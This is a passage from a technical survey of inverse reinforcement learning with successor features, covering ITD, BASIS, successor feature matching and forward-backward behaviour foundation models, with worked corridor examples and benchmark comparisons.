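Swapping the weights reverses which choice is better, and the agent doesn't have to relearn anything about the corridor. Barreto and colleagues compare such a change to the way an animal values water more when thirsty and food more when hungry.

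An observer can run the same calculation backwards. The advantage of going left is

Q(left) − Q(right) = 0.81w_red − 0.9w_green.

If the agent always takes the better action, its choice to go left shows that this difference is not negative. A red fruit must therefore be worth at least 1.11 times as much to the agent as a green one, assuming it likes both.

If the agent instead follows the exponential rule, it goes left with probability 0.59 under the first pair of weights and 0.38 under the second. Each time it goes left, the odds in favour of the first pair are multiplied by about 1.55. An observer who starts with even odds needs to see it go left on seven separate runs to be 95 per cent confident that the first pair is correct.

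### Each policy has its own successor features

These figures assume that the agent never turns back. An agent that prefers green but has taken one step left would do better to turn round. It would then reach the green fruit on its fourth step, which is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, whereas carrying on to the red fruit is worth 0.405. An agent that prefers red should turn round after a step to the right, because the red fruit is then worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 and the green fruit 0.45.

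These agents therefore lose less reward from a wrong first step than the table implies. With the corrected values, the exponential rule gives a probability of going left of 0.54 for the agent that prefers red and 0.46 for the one that prefers green. The observer now needs 19 choices to reach 95 per cent confidence, and an observer who kept the old ψ would become confident far too soon.

*Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert, Tellex and Littman, 2017) illustrates the general problem with two small environments that differ only in two rewards. This difference changes the best action in one state, which changes the successor features of the state before it. The paper concludes that successor features learned for an old goal can only give the agent a starting point for learning a new one.

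The old ψ is a better starting point when the best policy changes less. On a ten-by-ten grid, moving the start and goal by one cell did little harm, and keeping the old ψ made relearning much faster. In a harder test, Lehnert and colleagues moved the goal from corner to corner. The agent with successor features averaged 34.5 steps per run, while one that learned Q-values directly averaged 99.5, but the successor-feature agent had to return to almost random exploration after each move. When it kept exploring at a fixed rate of 30 per cent, it learned to reach the first corner but hit the 200-step limit after the goal moved.

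Barreto and colleagues reduce the problem by storing successor features for several policies. For each action, the agent computes w · ψ under every stored policy and uses the highest result, a method called generalised policy improvement. In the corridor, one stored policy might always head for red and another for green. If red is worth 1 and green 0.5, the highest values are 0.81 for left and 0.656 for right, the same as the corrected values.

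The combined policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as every stored policy, provided that the successor features are accurate. Its shortfall from the best policy for the new goal is at most

2/(1 − γ) × φ_max × (distance from w to the nearest practised goal),

where φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector. In the corridor, the nearest practised goal is (1, 0), at a distance of 0.5, so the bound is 20 × 1 × 0.5 = 10. This is no help when the best possible return is 0.81. The bound is more useful for showing that practising a wider range of goals helps, because a new goal is then more likely to be close to a familiar one.

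In practice the method can work much better than the bound suggests. Barreto and colleagues tested it on a sequence of 250 tasks in a four-room building, where the rewards for picking up objects changed from task to task. The method earned more than twice the average return of one that reused old policies without successor features.

### Inferring features, predictions and goals together

In these experiments the agent could observe its rewards, but a self-driving car watching other drivers cannot observe theirs and may not know which features matter to them. *PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) addresses this case with inverse temporal-difference learning (ITD). Ordinary temporal-difference learning starts from known rewards and adjusts its predictions until successive predictions agree, whereas ITD starts from predictions that explain what the observed agents did and works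 back to the rewards.

The observer needs demonstrations from several agents in one environment, each labeled with the agent that produced it. All the agents share one set of features φ, which a neural network computes from the state and action. Each agent k has its own successor features ψ_k and preference vector w_k. Training alternates between two losses.

The behavioural-cloning loss measures how badly the model predicts agent k's recorded actions:

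−log π_k(a | s), where π_k(a | s) = exp(ψ_k(s, a) · w_k) / Σ_b exp(ψ_k(s, b) · w_k).

Training adjusts ψ_k and w_k to reduce the loss. A small penalty on the absolute values of the weights encourages each agent's goal to depend on only a few features.

The consistency loss measures how far the successor features are from satisfying their Bellman equation:

‖ψ_k(s, a) − φ(s, a) − γψ_k(s′, a′)‖,

where s′ and a′ are the next recorded state and action. Reducing it adjusts φ and ψ_k, with the last term held fixed during each update.

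The corridor example shows how this loss locates the source of a reward. As the agent walks left, the red entry of its successor features is 0.81, then 0.9, then 1. Subtracting 0.9 times the next value from each gives 0.81 − 0.81 = 0, then 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and finally 1, because nothing follows the last step. So the red feature is active only when the agent picks the fruit.

After training, w_k · φ(s, a) gives agent k's reward up to scale and potential shaping. ITD doesn't need the preference vector when there is only one agent. It then learns a Q-function and subtracts the discounted next value, much as IQ-Learn does. With several agents, the same φ must fit all of their behaviour, so what the observer learns from one agent can help it interpret another.

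ITD has no inner loop and doesn't need to interact with the environment, but it learns a separate ψ_k for every agent. The observer can reuse φ for a new agent but still has to learn that agent's ψ and w from its demonstrations.

### How well the inferred rewards work

To test ITD, Filos and colleagues trained new agents on the inferred rewards and measured how much true reward they earned. They used Roundabout, a driving simulation in which the other cars take different exits; CoinGrid, a small grid with coloured coins; and FruitBot, a video game in which the agent sees only the screen. A score of 1 equals the return of an agent trained on the true reward.

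| Method | Roundabout | CoinGrid | FruitBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITD | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| GAIL (plain adversarial imitation) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| SQIL (imitation by reinforcement learning) | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

ITD did best in Roundabout and CoinGrid but brought no clear gain in FruitBot, where every method scored poorly. Each score is an average of only three runs. The new agents acted in the same environments as the demonstrators, so the experiments did not test whether the rewards would transfer to different dynamics. Filos and colleagues did not include AIRL in the comparison.

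The features ITD learned in CoinGrid were easy to interpret. One responded mainly to red coins, another to green and a third to yellow, although nobody had specified that colour mattered.

Filos and colleagues also let the observer learn its own tasks using the same φ. They added a third loss, the difference between w_ego · φ(s, a) and the reward the observer received, where w_ego is the observer's preference vector. The observer's successes and failures could then improve the features it used to interpret others. They call the combined method ΨΦ-learning.

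In Roundabout, behaviour cloning fitted its training data well but predicted little over 80 per cent of other drivers' actions in recordings it had not seen. ITD alone did about the same, but accuracy rose to about 95 per cent when the observer also practised a series of driving tasks. The result suggests that an observer's own practice can help it understand others, although better predictions do not prove that the inferred goals are right. BASIS, which two of the same researchers helped develop, builds on this idea by having the observer practise first.

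Another CoinGrid test shows that little is left to learn once the observer has learned the features. Filos and colleagues gave the observer four combinations of rewards and penalties for red and green coins. After one episode of each task, the observer earned the maximum reward on all four, while SQIL did so on only one and needed up to 100 episodes for the rest. The observer could see its own rewards in this test, so it could find the new w by ordinary regression, which is easier than inferring w from another agent's actions.

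### The missing entropy term

ITD uses ψ · w in the exponential rule. Because ψ · w sums only weighted features, it omits the entropy bonus included in the soft Q-values of maximum-entropy IRL. ITD's use of the rule is therefore exact for an agent whose choices depend on the ordinary value of its own noisy policy, but approximate for a maximum-entropy agent.

The error carries over into the inferred reward. For a maximum-entropy agent, the value of the next state is the average Q-value of its choices there plus their entropy, H(s′). The consistency loss subtracts only the discounted average, so even with perfect training the result, apart from shaping, is

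inferred reward = r(s, a) + γE[H(s′)].

Suppose a step leads to a junction where the agent takes either of two roads with equal probability. The entropy of that choice is log 2 ≈ 0.69, so with γ = 0.9 the step seems to be worth 0.62 more than it is. That is a large error if a red fruit is worth 1. The observer might mistake the agent's indecision at junctions for a preference for them. The error is small for agents that nearly always make the same choice in a given state.

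Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, restore the bonus by adding the expected future entropy to every entry of ψ. Multiplying by w then multiplies the entropy by the sum of the weights. The answer is correct if the weights add up to 1, and Hunt and colleagues limit their method to nonnegative weights that meet this condition. Weights of 1 and 0.5 would count the entropy one and a half times, and weights of 1 and −1 would leave it out.

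Storing the entropy as a separate entry with a fixed weight would remove this restriction. But the expected entropy depends on the policy, like the rest of ψ, so the observer would still have to correct it for a new goal. Hunt and colleagues prove that generalised policy improvement also works with values that include entropy, so an agent can still reuse several stored policies.

### Imitation without a reward

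An observer who only wants to imitate an expert can use successor features without working out the expert's goal. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, compare the expert's expected successor features at the start of a task, ψ_E, with the learner's, ψ_π. They then train the learner on the reward

φ(s) · (ψ_E − ψ_π).

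Among weight vectors of the same length, ψ_E − ψ_π maximizes the amount by which the expert outscores the learner. This subtraction therefore replaces the discriminator used in adversarial imitation.

Suppose an expert in the corridor always goes left, while the learner goes left half the time. Their successor features are (0.81, 0) and (0.405, 0.45), so the difference is (0.405, −0.45). Using this difference as the reward weights rewards the learner for picking red and penalizes it for picking green, even if the expert likes green fruit. Once the learner matches the expert, the difference is zero. The weights describe what the learner still has to change, so they do not estimate what the expert wants.

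Jain and colleagues tested learners on ten simulated robot tasks, such as walking, running and jumping, with one demonstration per task. Their method used only the expert's states, not its actions, and learned its own features by predicting the next state. Every run lasted 1,000 steps, in line with Gleave and Toyer's advice. Over ten repetitions, the method's average return, scaled against random behaviour and the expert, was 16 per cent higher than that of the competing methods.

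It had the highest return on six of the ten tasks. On the four-legged robot's running task, its return was 672, compared with 434 for the next best method. On the two-legged Cheetah's running task, its return was 649, below the best competitor's 782. Although IQ-Learn was given the expert's actions, it did much worse than in Garg and colleagues' tests.

Successor feature matching was also less sensitive to the reinforcement learning algorithm used to improve the policy. With an older, weaker algorithm, it scored 706 on the four-legged running task, while two adversarial methods fell to 107 and 94. Each learner still needed a million steps of interaction. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve exploration, and suggest combining it with restarts from the expert's states or with stored expert data.

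### When the environment changes too

Successor features combine the environment's dynamics with the policy's choices. If the floor becomes slippery, the agent's goal may stay the same, but ψ will be out of date. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) points out that ITD and successor feature matching also need complete recordings of the expert.

ConTraIRL is designed for new combinations of familiar dynamics and goals. For example, the learner may have seen a robot run forwards with healthy legs and backwards with a damaged one, and now has to run forwards with the damaged leg. One network learns a description of each state that depends on the dynamics, and another learns one that depends on the goal. The method compares the descriptions of the learner's states with those of earlier experts who shared either the dynamics or the goal, and adds the two similarities to form a reward. It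 needs only a few expert states from the new combination.

ConTraIRL earned the highest return on all four simulated control problems tested, and it succeeded more often than the methods it was compared with on simulated assistive-robot tasks. But it requires the environment to supply labels for the dynamics, the goal and the current stage of the task, so it can construct a reward for a known goal under new conditions but cannot infer an unfamiliar agent's goal.

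## BASIS: using one's own learning to read another agent's goal

BASIS, which Abdulhai and colleagues introduced a year after ITD, learns its features from rewards that the observer receives itself, whereas ITD learns them from other agents' choices without seeing any rewards. The observer practises several tasks in an environment, then watches a new agent pursue a different goal there. If the observer has already learned to tell red, orange and green fruit apart, it only has to work out how much the new agent values each colour, without first having to discover from a few demonstrations that colour matters.

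BASIS stands for Behavior Acquisition through Successor-feature Intention inference from Samples. The name also refers to a basis in linear algebra, which is a set of vectors that can be combined to make any other vector in a space. Abdulhai and colleagues want the practised tasks to combine in the same way to represent any other goal.

### Phase one: practising with known rewards

During practice, the observer learns features φ and successor features ψ that all tasks share, and a separate preference vector w_k for each task k. Each is a list of 64 numbers, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean. The examples here use one number per fruit colour to keep the arithmetic short.

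Training reduces three losses. Suppose the observer takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′. The Q loss is

(r + γ max_b ψ(s′, b) · w_k − ψ(s, a) · w_k)².

This is ordinary Q-learning with each Q-value written as ψ · w_k. Suppose a task rewards only red fruit, and the observer, two steps from a red fruit, estimates the value of the first step at 0.7. The second step is worth 1, so with γ = 0.9 the first is worth 0.9, and training raises the estimate toward 0.9. After many such corrections, the observer can do the task well.

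The reward loss is

(r − φ(s, a) · w_k)².

It makes the features and weights reproduce the rewards the observer received. If picking an orange fruit earns 0.5 in one task and nothing in another, φ has to respond to orange fruit, and the two tasks' preference vectors have to weight that response differently.

The third loss is ITD's consistency loss, which keeps ψ equal to the discounted sum of future features. BASIS needs this link because the observer later explains actions with ψ · w and computes rewards with φ · w. If ψ and φ were unrelated, the observer could not infer anything about an agent's rewards from the weights that explained its actions.

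Successor features depend on the policy, so sharing ψ between tasks is an approximation. In the corridor with red fruit to the left and green to the right, ψ(left) is (0.81, 0) for an agent that prefers red and (0, 0.729) for one that prefers green and turns back, so a shared ψ cannot be exact for both.

The Q loss doesn't require ψ to match the amounts of fruit that a real policy would collect. If the practised goals are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), the values ψ(left) = (0.594, 0.432) and ψ(right) = (0.275, 0.763) give the correct Q-values for both, although no policy collects fruit in those amounts. For a new goal, such as wanting only red fruit, these values put the advantage of going left at 0.32, when it is really 0.15. The consistency loss moves ψ towards amounts that real behaviour produces, but different tasks involve different behaviour, so ψ is still a compromise between them. BASIS therefore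 adjusts ψ again for each new agent.

### Phase two: inferring the new goal

The observer now receives demonstrations without rewards and takes these steps:

1. Start with φ and ψ from practice, and set w to the average of the vectors w_k.
2. Predict each recorded action by applying the exponential rule to ψ(s, a) · w.
3. Adjust w and ψ to make the recorded actions more probable.
4. Adjust ψ to reduce the consistency loss, keeping φ fixed.
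5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then report φ · w as the agent's reward.

Neither adjustment involves planning or acting in the environment, so there is no inner loop. Because φ is fixed, the observer has only 64 weights to describe the reward. If φ could change too, the observer could learn a new feature for every oddity in a short recording.

Suppose each practice task rewarded a different colour, so the learned vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The new agent's weights are (0.8, 0.2, 0), and it picks from the bowl of three fruits by the exponential rule. It takes red 50 per cent of the time, orange 27.5 per cent and green 22.5 per cent. A choice has no later consequences here, so ψ equals φ and only w has to change. Suppose also that the observer has watched enough choices to know these shares, and that each step adds to each colour's weight its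 observed share minus its predicted share. Then w changes as follows.

| Steps taken | Red | Orange | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.237 | 0.153 |
| 5 | 0.752 | 0.197 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.795 | 0.195 | 0.010 |

The weights approach (0.8, 0.2, 0), which depends on the starting weights as well as the observed choices. Each step adds as much to some weights as it subtracts from others, so their total stays at 1, its value after practice. An observer starting from (0, 0, 0) would end near (0.467, −0.133, −0.333), which predicts exactly the same choices.

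The starting point also supplies a value for anything the demonstrations do not test. If the bowl never held a green fruit, the weight on green would stay at 1/3, which would be a reasonable guess for an agent drawn at random from the practised goals but is wrong for this agent.

An average of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) favours no colour, so it doesn't help the observer guess that this agent prefers red. In this example, practice helps mainly because the observer already has features for the three colours. Abdulhai and colleagues give two different starting points for w. Their description of the method uses the average, but their introduction says that w starts at random.

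*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) gives a closely related update that makes the influence of the prior explicit. For experts who all act in the same environment, it amounts to

w ← w + η[N(ψ(s, a) − Σ_b π(b | s)ψ(s, b)) − (w − w₀)/σ²],

where N is the number of recorded actions, η sets the step size, w₀ is the goal the observer expects in advance, and σ² sets how far it expects agents to differ from w₀. The first part is again observed minus predicted. The second pulls w back towards w₀, and its relative influence shrinks as N grows. BASIS has no such pull, so after long training its starting point matters mainly for weights that the recorded choices leave undetermined.

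The same paper shows how an observer can go wrong if it does not notice that circumstances vary. An expert had two routes to a reward and preferred the one without a penalty, but that route was usually unavailable. Ordinary IRL had no information about which routes were open, so it could explain the expert's repeated use of the penalised route only by making that route look attractive. When the observer used successor features that matched the circumstances of each demonstration, it learned rewards that could train a new policy to do as well as one trained on the true rewards. BASIS could go wrong in the same way if the state the observer sees leaves out something that affects the agent's options.

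### Which goals the features can express

If a new preference vector is a weighted sum of the practised ones, its reward is the same weighted sum of the practised rewards:

φ · (c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃) = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + c₃r₃,

assuming that practice has reduced the reward loss to zero. An observer that has practised collecting each colour can therefore represent a mixture such as (0.8, 0.2, 0). It can also represent an agent that likes red and avoids orange, (1, −1, 0), although none of its practice tasks penalised fruit.

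No combination of fruit rewards describes the goal of an agent that wants to stay close to the walls. Three practice tasks constrain the reward along at most three directions in a space of 64. Phase two could use the other 61 to fit the agent's movements, but the reward loss never constrained what those directions mean. The observer might then predict the recorded actions well and still report a reward that makes no sense elsewhere on the grid.

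Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that someone has to design the training tasks to suit the expert's goal. The designer must therefore know roughly what a new agent might want before anyone has observed it. This is easy for a grid with three kinds of fruit but harder for human drivers, who may care about things the designer never thought to reward.

### Tests on fruit and traffic

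Abdulhai and colleagues tested BASIS in three simulated environments, running each experiment with ten random seeds. In Fruit-Picking, the observer practised three tasks and then watched an agent that wanted mostly red fruit and some orange, but had no interest in green. In Highway, it practised ten driving tasks before watching a driver that preferred the left lane, high speed and a long following distance. Roundabout is also a driving environment, but they do not report how many practice tasks it used.

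The three baselines included IQ-Learn, which learns from the new demonstrations alone, and a multi-task IRL method that pre-trained on demonstrations of the practice tasks. Comparing BASIS with the multi-task method is the most direct test of whether an observer learns more from receiving rewards than from watching someone else earn them.

BASIS had the lowest value difference, and it surpassed the baselines' final results with less than a third of the demonstrations. Its reward error was lowest after about 100 demonstrations in Fruit-Picking and after one in Highway. Abdulhai and colleagues report that BASIS was up to ten times more accurate at recovering the reward than IRL pre-training and earned up to 15 times more true reward than imitation learning.

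One demonstration can be enough because it contains many decisions, and a few informative ones can single out one goal among many.

The "up to" figures describe the most favourable comparisons, and a ratio of returns can be large because a baseline earns almost nothing. The absolute results in Fruit-Picking are more modest. With 10,000 demonstrations, the learned policy still earned only 25 to the expert's 40, a value difference of 15. That is about 63 per cent of the expert's return, even though the reward error had been lowest after about 100 demonstrations.

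A poor estimate of ψ could explain why a good reward did not lead to a better policy. For the fruit gatherer on the grid, going left was worth 1.156 and going right 1.076. If the observer had the weights exactly right but underestimated the red part of ψ(left) by 0.1, going left would seem worth only 1.056, and its own agent would go right. Training a new policy from scratch on the inferred reward would show whether the reward or ψ was at fault.

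Comparing reward errors also tends to favour an observer that has seen rewards before, because the overall level of the weights cannot be inferred from choices. In the bowl example, the weights that started from zero have a squared error of 0.11, while those that started from practice are almost exact, yet both predict the same choices. This could explain part of BASIS's advantage in reward error. The value difference avoids this problem because it does not depend on the level of the inferred weights.

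### How much of the gain comes from practice

Abdulhai and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. They conclude that both practice and successor features contributed. However, the version without practice matched or beat all three baselines in Fruit-Picking and Highway, so some of BASIS's lead there must come from how it fits demonstrations rather than from past experience. The evidence for practice is better in Roundabout, where the version without practice did not match all the baselines.

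Fruit-Picking is also an easy test of generalisation. The new goal looks like a mixture of the three practised goals, so the observer had to interpolate between goals it already knew. That is useful, but it differs from recognising an unfamiliar kind of goal. A harder test would give the new agent a dislike that no practice task included, or a concern for something other than fruit.

Abdulhai and colleagues built the multi-task IRL baseline themselves instead of running a published meta-IRL method. They argued that most of these methods were tabular, meaning that they need a table of states. That objection partly applies to MandRIL, which depends on exact planning, but not to PEMIRL, which had already inferred rewards for simulated robots with continuous movements. The experiments therefore show that BASIS beat one way of pre-training on demonstrations, but not that it would have beaten the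 best method available in 2022.

### Practice compared with demonstrations of other tasks

Practice can be expected to teach features efficiently, because rewards show the value of each event directly, while another agent's choices are only indirect evidence of it. An observer that picks one red and one orange fruit, and receives rewards of 1 and 0.5, knows both weights exactly. When it could only watch an agent choose a direction in the corridor, it needed 19 choices to decide between two candidate goals with 95 per cent confidence.

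Practice also takes the observer into states that a competent expert avoids. A learner that reaches dead ends learns what happens there, and can recognise when another agent is taking a detour to avoid one. This would fit the finding by Filos and colleagues that an observer predicted other drivers better once it also practised driving.

Practising tasks does not show an observer which goals are common among other agents. Watching many earlier agents would give it evidence about what the next one will want, but the designer chooses the practice tasks. If the designer sets two tasks that reward red and one that rewards green, the average preference vector will favour red, whether or not real agents do. The prior in BASIS therefore reflects the designer's expectations, much as Ramachandran and Amir's hand-chosen priors reflected theirs.

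Experience with other tasks helps less when demonstrations of the new goal are plentiful. When Liu and Zhang provided few demonstrations, MPG succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for plain adversarial imitation and 14 per cent for SQIL. With 200 demonstrations, MPG reached 85 per cent on five tasks, while cloning, SQIL and plain adversarial imitation averaged 70 per cent.

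#### Sharing without practice

In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) combine recorded demonstrations from many agents with different goals in one environment, and recover what each agent wants without rewards or a simulator. Their key assumption is that the agents' choices follow a small number of shared patterns.

The table gives the logarithm of the odds that three agents turn left at three junctions, so 0 means an even chance and positive numbers mean left is more likely.

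| | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent B | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Agent C | 0.5 | 1 | never observed |

If there are only two shared patterns, the first two junctions show that agent C is an equal mixture of A and B. Its missing entry for the third junction must then be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so we can predict that C would turn left there 88 per cent of the time without ever seeing it there. If B had never gone to the third junction either, the data would lack B's half of the mixture, and no number of recordings of A could supply it.

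In general, the agents observed at each state must together cover all the shared patterns. Tran and colleagues tested this by deleting observations. In some states they deleted observations of the agents that contributed most to one pattern, and in others they deleted the same number without targeting that pattern. The more targeted observations they deleted, the larger the error grew, mostly in that pattern. The variety of agents therefore had an effect separate from the number of observations. By the same reasoning, practising on thirty tasks that each reward red fruit to a different degree would teach an observer less about a stranger than practising on three tasks with different colours.

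Tran and colleagues use the soft Bellman equations to derive rewards from the completed choice probabilities. Many rewards fit, so to select one, they assume that they know a particular weighted average of the rewards in each state and that it is the same for every agent. They also calculate one reward component for each shared pattern and combine the components for each agent. With four patterns and 128 agents, this takes four computationally demanding calculations instead of 128, but makes the rewards slightly less exact. Adding an agent requires only a few new weights.

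Tran and colleagues ran their method on three simulated problems: navigation through four rooms, motorway driving and a recommender system whose users tire of topics. The table shows the correlation between the inferred and true rewards in states where the observer had seen other agents but not the agent in question. The data consisted of 500 decisions from each of 128 agents.

| Method | Driving | Four rooms | Recommender |
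|---|---|---|---|
| Shared patterns | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Grouping agents into four types | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Each agent separately | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

Sharing patterns was also about 13, 6 and 4 times faster on these problems than treating each agent separately. When each agent supplied 10,000 decisions, the separate method nearly caught up in driving but not in the other two environments. More recordings of an agent help little if it keeps avoiding the same states.

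In the recommender, Tran and colleagues then made each user's favourite genre harder to find, so that good behaviour led into states the user had rarely visited. The policies trained on the shared rewards did not get measurably worse as the share of unfamiliar states rose. IQ-Learn's return, as a percentage of the best possible return, fell by about 17 points for every additional tenth of time spent in unfamiliar states.

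These results weaken the case for rewarded practice where recordings of many different agents exist, as for an online shop or a road network. Practice remains attractive when there are few other agents to learn from, or when they all avoid the same states. BASIS assumes that a few shared features can describe every agent's reward, while Tran and colleagues assume that a few shared patterns can describe every agent's choices. One assumption doesn't guarantee the other, because a small change in a reward can make an agent take a completely different route. Tran and colleagues have tested theirs only on simulated agents.

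### What later papers have done with BASIS

Jain and colleagues cite BASIS as one of several methods that use successor features to estimate the value function that best explains an expert's behaviour. They contrast these methods with their own successor feature matching, which they say needs neither large, diverse datasets nor computationally intensive nested optimisation. The contrast only partly fits BASIS, which needs varied experience in advance but has no inner loop in its second phase. Unlike successor feature matching, BASIS also infers a goal. Jain and colleagues compared their method with cloning, IQ-Learn and three adversarial methods, but not with BASIS.

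Two papers from 2026 also use other tasks to interpret a new agent, but neither cites BASIS. Liu and Zhang used PEMIRL to represent meta-IRL. Tran and colleagues left out PEMIRL and similar methods because those methods need a simulator, a reason that would also have excluded BASIS. Gui and colleagues' review of successor-feature methods covers ITD and successor feature matching but not BASIS.

None of the comparisons in these papers settles whether an observer learns more from its own rewards or from other agents' demonstrations. A fair test would give both kinds of observer the same training tasks and the same amount of interaction, then measure how well they infer goals inside and outside the range of those tasks. It would also have to count the work of producing the demonstrations, since an expert that learned by trial and error has already done the kind of practice that the observer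 does in BASIS.

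## Pre-training on experience that carries no rewards

BASIS needs a designer to choose practice tasks that resemble the goals a new agent might have. An observer can do without the designer if it explores the environment without rewards and learns a policy for every goal it can represent. Researchers call this a behaviour foundation model, an agent pre-trained without task rewards that can produce policies for many rewards given later. When it observes a new agent, it already has the policies that the inner loop would otherwise compute, so it only has to find which one fits the agent's behaviour.

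### The forward-backward representation

Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced the main method for building these models, the forward-backward representation, in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021). It approximates the discounted visit counts of Dayan's successor representation, written M(s, a, s′) for visits to state s′ after action a in state s. If reaching s′ earns the reward r(s′), the action value is

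Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′),

summed over all states s′. A table of M is impractical when there are many states, so Touati and Ollivier use two neural networks instead, F (forward) and B (backward):

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is the share of the exploration data that falls in s′. Each network outputs a list of d numbers. The task vector z is another list of d numbers, and it identifies one policy, which always picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

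When someone supplies a reward, the observer averages over the exploration data to get

z = E[r(s)B(s)].

Substituting the approximation into the formula for Q shows why this works:

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · Σ ρ(s′)r(s′)B(s′) = F(s, a, z) · z.

The policy for z therefore always picks the action with the highest value under its own Q-function. No change of action can improve such a policy, so it is optimal. *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) restates Touati and Ollivier's theorem that this holds for every reward if the approximation is exact.

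The corridor with a red fruit three steps to the left and a green one two steps to the right has six cells. Suppose the exploration data cover them equally, so ρ = 1/6 for each. With d = 6 the representation can be exact. B(s′) has a 6 in the entry for s′ and zeros elsewhere, and F lists the discounted visits to each cell. If red is worth 1 and green 0.5, z is the list of rewards, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5). F · z is 0.81 for a step to the left. For a step to the right it is 0.656, because an agent with this goal would then turn back toward the red fruit.

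F(s, a, z) is a set of successor features that takes the goal as an input, so it avoids the compromise that BASIS makes by sharing one ψ between tasks.

Training needs only recorded transitions. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, describe the usual procedure, which repeats three steps:

1. Draw some recorded transitions (s, a, s′), and draw a task vector z for each.
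2. Adjust F and B so that the predicted visits after s and a equal one visit to s′ plus γ times the visits predicted from s′ under the policy for z.
3. Adjust the policy for z towards actions with a higher F(s, a, z) · z.

The observer generates its own practice tasks. Half of the task vectors point in random directions, and the other half are B(s) for some recorded state s, which represents the goal of reaching s.

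### From a demonstration to a task vector

An observer that has a demonstration instead of a reward must choose z another way. Pirotta and colleagues developed several methods for doing this, each based on an established principle of imitation.

The cloning method searches for the z whose policy makes the recorded actions most probable. It can learn a lot from a single demonstration because it adjusts only the entries of z (50 or 100 in the experiments) and every candidate policy is directed at some goal.

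The quickest method treats every state the expert visited as rewarded, setting r(s) = ρ_E(s)/ρ(s), where ρ_E(s) is the share of the demonstration spent in s. ρ cancels in the formula for z, so z becomes the average of B(s) over the states in the demonstration. A variant uses ρ_E/(ρ + ρ_E), which keeps the reward below 1.

Feature matching, which follows Abbeel and Ng, searches for a policy whose expected discounted total of B from each recorded state matches the demonstration's. Bellman matching checks the same agreement one step at a time. The visits predicted under z should equal the next recorded state plus γ times the visits predicted from that state.

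The last method, goal tracking, changes z at every step. It sets z to B of the state the expert reached ten steps later, so it follows the expert from point to point.

Pirotta and colleagues tested these methods on 21 simulated tasks: eight in a maze, five for a two-legged walker, and four each for Cheetah and a four-legged robot. They used public exploration data, recorded by an agent that sought out unfamiliar states, and gave each method one demonstration. The scores are average returns as a percentage of the expert's.

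| Method | Time to produce a policy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing z in a forward-backward model** | | |
| Goal tracking | under 5 seconds | 76.6 |
| Rewarding visited states | under 5 seconds | 68.8 |
| Rewarding visited states, reward below 1 | under 5 seconds | 68.5 |
| Cloning | 1 minute | 68.2 |
| Bellman matching | 4 minutes | 59.1 |
| Feature matching | 3 minutes | 50.9 |
| **Another pre-trained model** | | |
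| Goal-TD3 (trained only to reach given states) | under 5 seconds | 72.3 |
| **Training anew for each demonstration** | | |
| TD3-IL (reward of 1 for expert data, 0 for the rest) | 7 hours 3 minutes | 70.0 |
| SQIL | 10 hours 18 minutes | 60.5 |
| Behaviour cloning | 3 hours 14 minutes | 30.9 |
| IQ-Learn | 13 hours 17 minutes | 11.2 |

The main benefit of pre-training is speed. Rewarding visited states did about as well as TD3-IL, the best method that trains from scratch, but was at least 5,000 times faster once pre-training was done.

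The search for z can do badly from a poor starting point. Pirotta and colleagues started the cloning search from the z that rewards visited states. When they started it from a random z instead, its score fell from 68.2 to 19.1.

More demonstrations hardly helped the forward-backward methods, whereas the score of ordinary cloning rose from 30.9 with one demonstration to 76.0 with a hundred. Pirotta and colleagues attribute this to errors in F and B, which more demonstrations cannot correct. The exploration data also seem to limit performance. Rewarding visited states earned about 90 per cent of the expert's return when Cheetah had to walk but only a third when it had to run. TD3-IL, which used the same data, did even worse at running.

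### When the result is a usable reward

Every fixed z stands for a reward as well as a policy:

r_z(s) = φ(s) · z, where φ(s) = E[BBᵀ]⁻¹B(s).

The matrix E[BBᵀ] corrects for entries of B that overlap or differ in scale. In the corridor, this formula returns the original list of rewards. An observer could therefore infer z, compute r_z and use it as the reward to train a robot with a different body. But r_z describes the agent's goal only if the method for choosing z was designed to infer that goal.

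Rewarding visited states does not separate an agent's goal from the states it passes through on the way. If an agent walks left to the red fruit, it visits three of the six cells equally often, so each gets a reward of (1/3)/(1/6) = 2, and the two empty cells seem as valuable as the fruit. If someone moved the fruit to the right, an agent trained on this reward would still go left.

Two of the maze tasks show the same weakness. When the expert only had to reach the bottom-left room, the method scored 817 and the expert scored 813. When the expert was also penalized for moving counterclockwise, and so took the longer route, the method scored −77 and the expert scored 666. The method apparently learned the destination but not the penalty.

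Cloning is the closest to IRL because it searches for a reward whose best policy would have produced the recorded actions. But it returns only one of the rewards that fit, and it scored just 156 on the long-route task. Feature matching also compares behaviour, so it cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same visits.

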